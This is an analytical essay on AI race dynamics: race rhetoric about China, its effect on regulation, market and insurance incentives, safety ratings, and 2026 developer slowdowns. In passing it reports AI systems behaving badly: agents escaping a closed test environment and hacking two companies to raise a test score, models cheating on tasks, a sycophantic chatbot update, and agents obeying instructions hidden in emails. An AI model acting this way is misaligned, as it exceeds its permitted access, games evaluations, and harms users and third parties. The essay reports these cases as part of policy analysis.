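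People were far less likely to cooperate when the game was called the Wall Street Game, and most of them finished with fewer points, according to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), which accompanies a law school's classroom version. The name affected the first round as well as the game as a whole, so its effect did not come only from players reacting to each other. People asked to predict the players' choices expected the name to matter much less than it did, and knowing a player's reputation did not help them tell who would cooperate.

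Outsiders often explain a hasty launch at an AI company by the chief executive's character. The failed predictions in the experiment suggest that they may underrate the effect of how the situation is described. Character is still relevant in a company, because a chief executive can choose the description as well as respond to it.

Calling a game "Wall Street" could change what players want, by making selfishness seem acceptable. It could also change what they expect, by leading them to think the other player will betray them. The effect on expectations would matter more for AI, because in the models where both racing and restraint can last, companies choose between them based on what they expect of each other.

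Words can also encourage cooperation. Researchers usually keep suggestive language out of prisoner's dilemma experiments, but when they gave players the field's own terms, such as "cooperate" and "defect", people cooperated more than they did without any labels. In the AI race experiment, the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" may have made players more careful, while "technological supremacy" may have made them more competitive. Every player read both, so the results can't separate the two effects.

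The effect is probably smaller in an AI company, for two reasons. The Stanford students had little to go on except the name, whereas executives have sales figures, test results and years of experience with their rivals. In the experiment, both players heard the same name and knew that the other had heard it, whereas a code red goes to the staff of one company, and its competitors learn of it only if someone leaks it.

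A more direct test would be cheap to run. Researchers could repeat the AI race experiment with the same payoffs and the same Safe and Unsafe choices, but tell half of the pairs that they are competing for supremacy and the other half that they are developing a technology alongside another company. Any difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe would come from the wording.

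## Does talk of a race have an effect of its own?

Talk of a race with China helped delay an American government check on AI models in 2026 and probably helped weaken it. There is much less evidence that race talk makes companies test their own models less. Companies whose leaders warn of a dangerous rival usually do face one, so it is hard to separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the rivalry. Race talk is most likely to do harm when it exaggerates how close a rival is or how much the winner would gain.

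### Three separate dangers

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, asked what happens when people describe AI development as a race, as well as what happens when developers really do race. They separated three dangers:

1. The talk can do harm even if nobody races, because people who feel threatened find it harder to cooperate or to discuss what AI should be for.
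2. An actual race can lead developers to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely.
3. Someone may win, and a company or country with a decisive lead in AI could gain dangerous power over everyone else.

More careful language would remove the first danger but not necessarily the other two. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted that the talk had some basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals.

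Ó hÉigeartaigh later became more critical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. If that is right, an American company that cites China as its reason to hurry is mainly trying to beat other American companies.

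Rendall and colleagues list three dangers: America could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. Because of the third, winning is dangerous for the winner too.

### What company leaders have said about China

The code red memos at Google and OpenAI were about rival companies. AI executives have often named China as the rival instead when speaking to governments and the public. The table gives some examples.

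| Date | Speaker and audience | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* |
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | With too many restrictions, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" | Transformer |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, to the Senate | A pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" | Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* |
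| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement | "America Must Win the AI War" | Transformer |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Abiri |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | It supports efforts to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" | Abiri |
| August 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, in a public essay | America needs to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" | Rendall and colleagues |

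Several of these statements came with a request. Altman told the officials that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, one of which was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. But Anthropic used its submission partly to ask for more government testing of powerful models, so the same argument can also support safety work.

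Transformer's article draws on a study that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Transformer disclosed that its main funder had also paid for research groups that shaped Biden's policy on China. The article is somewhat more credible because it criticises that policy.

Race talk can also attract investors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. This gives him a financial interest in the story, but he may well have chosen those investments because he believed it.

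### Do rivals hurry because of the talk?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country sees the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more in response. A collection of essays from Cambridge University, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, makes a similar argument.

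*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if American racing makes China more likely to race, America cannot treat China's choice as fixed. This matters because supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which America does better by racing whatever China does. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can likewise react to one another, which lets them hold back together.

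China's behaviour is mixed evidence that talk creates a race. American companies and officials have warned of a race since 2017, but China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. It has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a national AGI project would need. So nearly a decade of American talk has not yet led to the Chinese project that Altman described in 2017.

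Chinese leaders use competitive language. Abiri reports that in 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. This is hard to attribute to American speeches, because China had published its own plan to become a world leader in AI the year before. America's restrictions on chip exports, which began in October 2022, also gave China a much more concrete reason to compete than any speech.

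Companies also seem to respond more to rivals' products than to their words. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

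The Wall Street Game experiment suggests that a name can change what people expect of each other, but its players had no products to watch. Companies' internal schedules would be a better test. If a rival moved a launch forward after a code red leaked but before any new product appeared, that would support the idea that talk alone can hurry a release. Schedules showing that several rivals kept to their plans after such leaks would count against it.

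### Objections and excuses

Race talk might also make employees who raise concerns look disloyal. The closest thing to direct evidence is the reported order to "get in line" during Google's 2022 code red, but employees still objected to Bard's release. The order seems to have made managers give less weight to objections rather than made staff less willing to raise them.

A company could test this idea by counting how often reviewers objected to a launch, and how often they got it delayed, before and during a code red. If neither number fell, the idea would be wrong for that company.

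Clearer examples of people treating caution as disloyalty come from national politics. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, suggested that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for Chinese propaganda. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that America's new AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. The plan's first line describes a race for "global dominance". These are only anecdotes, and Sanders spoke out despite the likely criticism.

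Leaders may also use the race to justify what they already wanted to do. Arbel and Tokson warn that the race gives AI companies that neglect safety a "convenient alibi". A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* described race talk in America as partly a "rationalization of policy", but added that some people in both countries sincerely believe there is a race.

Talk of a race can't have decided the argument over chip exports, since both sides used it. Biden's officials restricted sales of advanced chips to China so that America would stay ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter limits. Nvidia, which makes the chips, replied that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company's idea of winning fitted its business interests.

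Some officials clearly believed the talk of a race with China, though. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Companies would look more sincere if they often cited the race as a reason for choices that cost them money.

If talk of a race is only an excuse, it should have little effect on decisions, because a leader could find another excuse. It could still matter when a leader has to persuade a board or a government that would not accept profit as a reason.

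### Persuading governments not to regulate

Trump's cancellation of an executive order in May 2026 is the clearest case of race talk affecting a safety measure. The order would have set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Trump called it off hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026).

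One draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). By 2 June Trump had issued an order that asked for up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Fear of losing the lead therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks and may have helped cut the review period by up to two thirds. The companies' lobbying could also explain the shorter period, and Trump may have cited China to defend a change the companies had already asked for.

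The Trump administration's earlier talk made its executive order on AI security harder to write. A former official told CyberScoop that the administration had come into office opposed to "guardrails" and now had no better word for the safeguards it wanted (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*).

Race talk does not always succeed. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. In 2025, advertisements invoked China to promote a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and California later adopted SB 53.

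Believing in a race does not always lead a government to deregulate. Biden's officials often worried about competition with China but still required AI companies to report safety information. Trump cancelled that requirement, citing the same competition. This suggests that a government's general attitude to regulation matters more than whether it believes in the race.

China may have made a similar choice. Its final rules for generative AI in July 2023 dropped a proposed licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri describes scholars who link the looser rules to competition with America, though he acknowledges the evidence is circumstantial because China's government makes such decisions in private.

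Once a government believes it is in an AI race, companies may be unable to persuade it otherwise. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump rejected it, largely because he saw AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Amodei had made much the same argument to the Senate in 2023. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi's.

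Records of officials' private discussions would help to show how much race talk affects their decisions. If officials had rejected safety rules for other reasons and brought up China only when writing the announcement, race talk would have had little effect on that decision.

### The missile gap

Around 1960, many Americans wrongly believed that their country lagged behind the Soviet Union militarily. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, some American forecasters predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about missile production. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that America was falling behind.

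In February 1961, weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to speed up production of submarine-launched Polaris missiles and to double production capacity for land-based Minuteman missiles. By September, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. America went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

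The false belief was not the only cause, since the previous administration had started both missile programmes and the armed forces wanted more weapons anyway. But correcting the belief did not reverse the plans it had helped justify. A code red could work the same way if staff had already reorganised their work by the time the company learned that its rival was weaker than it looked.

The Soviet Union eventually overtook America in the number of intercontinental missiles. This fits the idea that a false race can become a real one, although the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Soviet leaders another strong reason to build more.

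Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so a mistaken belief in an AI gap could last longer. This applies mainly to secret models, because anyone can test a public one.

America built an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). Germany surrendered in May 1945, but America continued the programme and tested its first bomb that July.

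### If the race is real

Race talk may simply describe what is happening. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. Some facts support this view. Abiri, who opposes using the race as an argument against regulation, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI.

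On this view, avoiding talk of a race would change very little. OpenAI's managers could have seen Gemini's growth in the user figures even if Altman had never written a memo. Microsoft cut its AI ethics staff without any known code red. Companies would still want customers, and governments would still want military power. Silence could also do harm by keeping a true warning from employees or voters.

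Some people also think the race is worth running. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI, when countries may misjudge each other. Reaching AGI sooner could shorten that period. This argument holds only if AGI makes the balance of power clearer and developers can control it when it arrives.

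This is a good defence of saying that companies and countries compete, but a weaker one of saying that one of them will win permanently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an "arms race", because AI has many uses besides weapons, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real but questions whether whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage. Arbel and Tokson note that competitors copy new methods quickly and customers can easily switch between models. They concede that a lasting lead is possible if AI can improve itself fast enough, but doubt that it will.

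Belief in a final victory should also affect safety more than any other part of the race story. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the enmity between two teams can take them from complete safety to an even chance of disaster. Talk that made each team more afraid of the other's success could therefore make the race much more dangerous, even if neither team became more capable.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials might reason this way. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three compared such reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Wang had paid for the advertisement about winning the "AI War" that same year. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, later came close to this reasoning when he ordered the military to adopt more AI. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect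 alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system's goals differ from those of the people using it.

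## Can rivalry make AI safer?

Rivalry can make AI safer when customers suffer from a fault, can see it and can switch to another company. It does much less to prevent harm that affects other people or appears late, which includes most of the disasters that safety frameworks cover. Developers have also copied safety practices from each other, though published documents have spread more easily than promises to stop.

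### What customers and courts can punish

Economists who study product safety generally accept that markets give companies a reason to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, applies this reasoning to AI. People who know a product is unsafe refuse to buy it or pay less for it. Its maker may also lose its reputation, face lawsuits and bring stricter regulation on the industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore invest in safety even if it cares only about profit.

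Rivalry can make a product safer only if customers know how dangerous it is, its maker knows too, and the maker pays for the harm. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI would meet these conditions. Customers can't check a complex model themselves, just as they can't check an aircraft's software, and developers may be overconfident about the model's safety. Some victims aren't customers. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, pedestrians were at risk as well as drivers.

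The table applies these conditions to four kinds of harm from AI.

| Harm | Who suffers | Can the customer see it? | Does competition reward prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email and leaks a company's files | Mainly the customer | Usually, once it happens | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusion | The customer | Often not, and the user may enjoy it | Little, and it may reward the fault |
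| A model helps someone attack strangers | Other people | Rarely | Mostly through courts, regulators and reputation |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Possibly everyone | Perhaps too late | Very little |

The flattering GPT-4o update did well in user tests before OpenAI withdrew it, so customers sometimes reward a product that harms them.

Consumers can reward a company for its principles. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, but its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) suggested that choosing competitive power over safety "may not be a winning strategy with consumers". But Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause that same week. The public noticed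 the Pentagon dispute and apparently did not punish the change to a long policy document, although that change could matter more for safety.

Courts could make companies pay for harms that customers overlook. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance publication, cites a study in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. But patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases, and the 10% the study classed as personal injury included privacy violations. The total is therefore weak evidence that courts punish dangerous models.

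The growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google gives developers a financial reason to protect users whom they might otherwise try to keep with flattery. This incentive is weaker when nobody can trace a harm to a particular model, as may happen after a fraud or a cyberattack.

A very large disaster would also cost more than any developer could pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society, but the owners of a $1 trillion company can lose at most $1 trillion, so it is worth at most $1 billion to them. A company that cared only about profit would not buy it. Askell and colleagues made the same point in general terms.

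### What insurers demand

Insurance could strengthen the market's reward for care. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how companies might improve their safety practices to get lower premiums, and how those practices could then become industry standards. Insurers that sell AI policies often run simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

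Insurers have also begun making demands of businesses that use AI. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* lists human review of AI-assisted messages to clients, limits on entering sensitive data into public models, and records of the AI's output. These demands were still informal, and they mainly protect the insured business and its clients.

The largest AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy against model errors with a limit of $50 million, while insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest companies may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that cover on the scale these companies want doesn't exist.

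In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, without a cap. These move some of the cost of a fault back to the developer.

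Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Competition may discourage some insurers from using the exclusions, since Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs excludes AI.

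It is unclear whether these exclusions would make AI more or less safe. A company without insurance bears its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it also avoids the insurer's tests and conditions, which may be the only outside checks a small business faces.

### Do companies copy good practice?

Anthropic hoped that its 2023 safety framework would start a "race to the top", in which developers are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". In February 2026, Anthropic reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies had also introduced classifiers like Anthropic's, which screen questions and answers for help with biological weapons. These classifiers help protect people who aren't customers, so one company's example can lead others to adopt safeguards that the market doesn't reward.

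In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. He accepts that competition can improve safety but argues that someone must also raise the minimum standard, because one careless developer could cause a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found in June 2026 that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had no framework. It also noted that other developers published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so regulation may have prompted some of the changes that Anthropic attributes to its example.

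Askell and colleagues' theory helps to explain which practices spread. Companies find it easier to adopt a safety practice together under five conditions:

- They trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone takes part.
- A company that takes part loses little if its rivals don't.
- A company gains little by cheating.
- They all suffer if nobody takes part.

A company loses little by publishing a framework, even if a rival publishes nothing, but it could lose billions by pausing work on a profitable model while a rival continues. The theory therefore predicts that documents will spread further than pauses, and they have. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own.

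However, rivals don't always copy practices that are easy to adopt. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, and Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies in the index to publish both its chatbot's standing instructions and a full description of how the model should behave. Perhaps too few customers ask for these practices.

Bad practice can spread in the same way. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, that take rivals' models into account when judging risk under their frameworks. But Google DeepMind had made its safeguards partly dependent on other developers a year before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic can't have prompted every weakening of commitments.

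Governments can help good practice spread. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have outsiders assess their safety practices, and give the results to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the accord added little to what the leading developers had already promised. The accord could matter more at xAI, where the index's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

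### Do safety ratings help?

Ratings could solve part of the information problem by letting customers compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, says it publishes its index to create reputational pressure that counters the incentives to put profit first. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows each company's overall score, out of a maximum of 4.3, and its results in three of the six areas they assessed.

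| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F |
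| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The nine companies average about 1.3 on the index's scale for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety, which concerns catastrophic loss of control over AI. This fits the idea that companies pay more attention to harms their customers notice. But nobody has worked out how to control much more capable AI, so grades for existential safety would probably be low even without competition.

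There is little sign that the ratings have led companies to improve. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, Meta got a higher grade, three got the same grade and four got a lower one. The comparison isn't exact, because the institute added two measures of current harm and one reviewer. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, so a company can respond to reputational pressure by withholding information.

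The grades reflect judgement as well as evidence, because reviewers could decide how much each measure counted. The institute also could not verify companies' statements. Its founder, Max Tegmark, has blamed AI companies for creating the race by resisting regulation. The grades are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

A newer rating, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, tests the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker, which covers 17 tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting hidden instructions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared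 with 94.3% for an Nvidia model. Businesses can use these figures when choosing an AI agent.

An accounting firm has less use for the results on weapons. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. That difference could matter a great deal to the public, but the firm gains nothing directly from choosing the safer model. Governments and large insurers would have more reason to use these results.

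Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it rates. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's clients. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. The poor results for xAI and one of Google's models are some evidence that it doesn't favour clients.

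### Must a careful company be near the front?

Defenders of Anthropic argue that it has to build leading models to influence the industry. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarises their reasoning that, if the company stayed out, "labs that care less about safety" would set the frontier. A leading company can also hire the best safety researchers and publish practices that others take seriously. The Pentagon dispute supports their argument, because a refusal carries more weight coming from a company whose model the customer wants.

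The argument holds only if this influence does more good than the harm the company causes by adding to the race. The rumour that reportedly hurried ChatGPT's release suggests that a careful company can speed up its rivals before it has released anything.

Staying near the front may also require a careful company to do the work it most wants to approach slowly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that new models might arrive too quickly to evaluate and protect properly. A prospectus has to list things that could go wrong, so the warning isn't a forecast, but the company was describing a business plan that could move faster than its own safety tests.

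A company can have influence without being first. Askell and colleagues note that a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation, and they cite work finding that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. Anthropic, for example, released its chatbot after OpenAI did and still succeeded. The argument therefore supports being among the leading developers more than it supports racing for the lead.

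### Does early release reveal faults in time?

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. Supporters of this approach argue that the public finds faults that testers miss, and that it is better to find them while models are relatively weak. Anthropic similarly warned investors that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

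Early release works best when a fault appears quickly, does limited damage and is easy to correct. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that lets people download a model can't withdraw the copies they have made, and Gray Swan found that downloadable models were generally easier to manipulate.

The argument also weakens as models improve. Askell and colleagues warned that a "wait and see" approach exposes the public to failures that may be irreversible and that become more likely as people rely on AI for more important tasks. The argument was stronger for releasing ChatGPT in 2022 than it is for releasing a model that can attack well-protected computer systems.

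Companies can find many faults without a public release. Gray Swan runs an online arena where about 15,000 security experts try to make models misbehave, in some cases before release. These experts are good at finding ways around safeguards, but they are less likely to discover that a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it over several months. A gradual release to ordinary users may be the only realistic way to learn that.

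Delaying a public release doesn't remove every danger, because employees may already be using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If a company would otherwise use a powerful model in secret, the public would at least learn from an earlier release that it exists. But the company could disclose that without launching a product or shortening its tests.

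### Would a single developer be worse?

Some people defend rivalry because they fear monopoly. A company with no competitors could hold dangerous power, and its customers could not leave if its product was unsafe. Askell and colleagues cite Sheshinski's 1976 economic work to support the view that a developer able to keep rivals out would still have some market reasons to invest in safety, but weaker ones. Outsiders would also have no comparable company to judge its tests against.

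A monopolist would have less reason to trade safety for speed, like a developer with a wide lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it would also have less reason to worry about losing customers over faults. Competition is therefore probably better at preventing faults that annoy customers. Monopoly could be safer when a disaster would mostly hurt other people, because the fear of losing customers does little to prevent such disasters and the developer would have more time to work on safety.

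Rivalry may also end in the monopoly that its defenders fear. Breitmoser and colleagues, cited by Askell and colleagues, report that races to stay technologically ahead tend to end with one entrenched leader. If AI progress came in sudden leaps, the winner might gain enough power to undermine its competitors.

There is a middle ground between a race and a monopoly. Drug companies compete to reach the market, but regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety they can get away with. AI companies could likewise share a minimum safety standard and compete on everything else. They would have to show that the agreement was about safety, since critics may call a joint slowdown collusion. Askell and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a race to cut safety with a price war, which mostly benefits customers, whereas cuts to safety can injure people who never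 bought the product.

### Can a code red improve safety?

A code red can improve safety if the fault that customers complain about is also dangerous. Askell and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that reliably works as intended. By that definition, some of the work that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ordered in his December 2025 memo was safety work, because he asked for greater reliability. Customer anger can also push a company to fix a fault quickly. Adler quotes a Sunday message in which Altman promised fixes "asap, some today".

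GPT-5.2 is better at resisting instructions hidden in emails, which protects both customers and the public. The improvement probably had little to do with the code red, but it shows that commercial and safety goals can coincide.

Greater reliability can make a model less safe when a user wants something harmful, because a model that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to a criminal. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said that in cases of suicide and cyberattack, making models do what people want is arguably "working 'too well'". The memo's call for fewer refusals could therefore undo some of the benefit of greater reliability.

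When declaring a code red, a company could reduce this conflict by exempting safety staff from transfers and refusing to end the emergency until the model had passed the same misuse tests as its predecessor. Journalists who described Altman's memo did not report any such condition.

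## Did developers slow down in 2026, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their most advanced work in 2026 while competing hard with each other and with Google, so competition does not always prevent delays. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and both companies kept launching other products. OpenAI seems to have slowed down mainly because its AI agents had attacked other companies. There is little sign that it was counting on its rivals to slow down too.

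### OpenAI was behind

OpenAI had good reason to hurry in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue growth and valuation, according to a July Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion, largely because software engineers had flocked to its programming tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, had disappointed the company, and ChatGPT had missed an internal goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Some of OpenAI's largest investors were privately worried about how much it was spending.

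In March an OpenAI employee asked a top executive why Anthropic kept setting the terms "and we are reacting". OpenAI had reacted in its business dealings too, rushing to sign a deal with the chipmaker Cerebras when it heard that Anthropic was negotiating with the company.

By July OpenAI was recovering. Its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was popular with developers, and Anthropic widened access to its Fable model in response. A delay at that point would put the recovery at risk.

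### What OpenAI held back

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

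OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the pause covered much of the company's model development, which sounds broader. Outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed OpenAI's work because they don't know how much computing power stood idle. OpenAI also deactivated one of the models involved in the attack, an unreleased one that it has not named, according to Fortune (2026).

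OpenAI stopped some training for longer. It held back its larger runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, until it had set stricter rules for them. It restarted the largest on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also quoted Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work.

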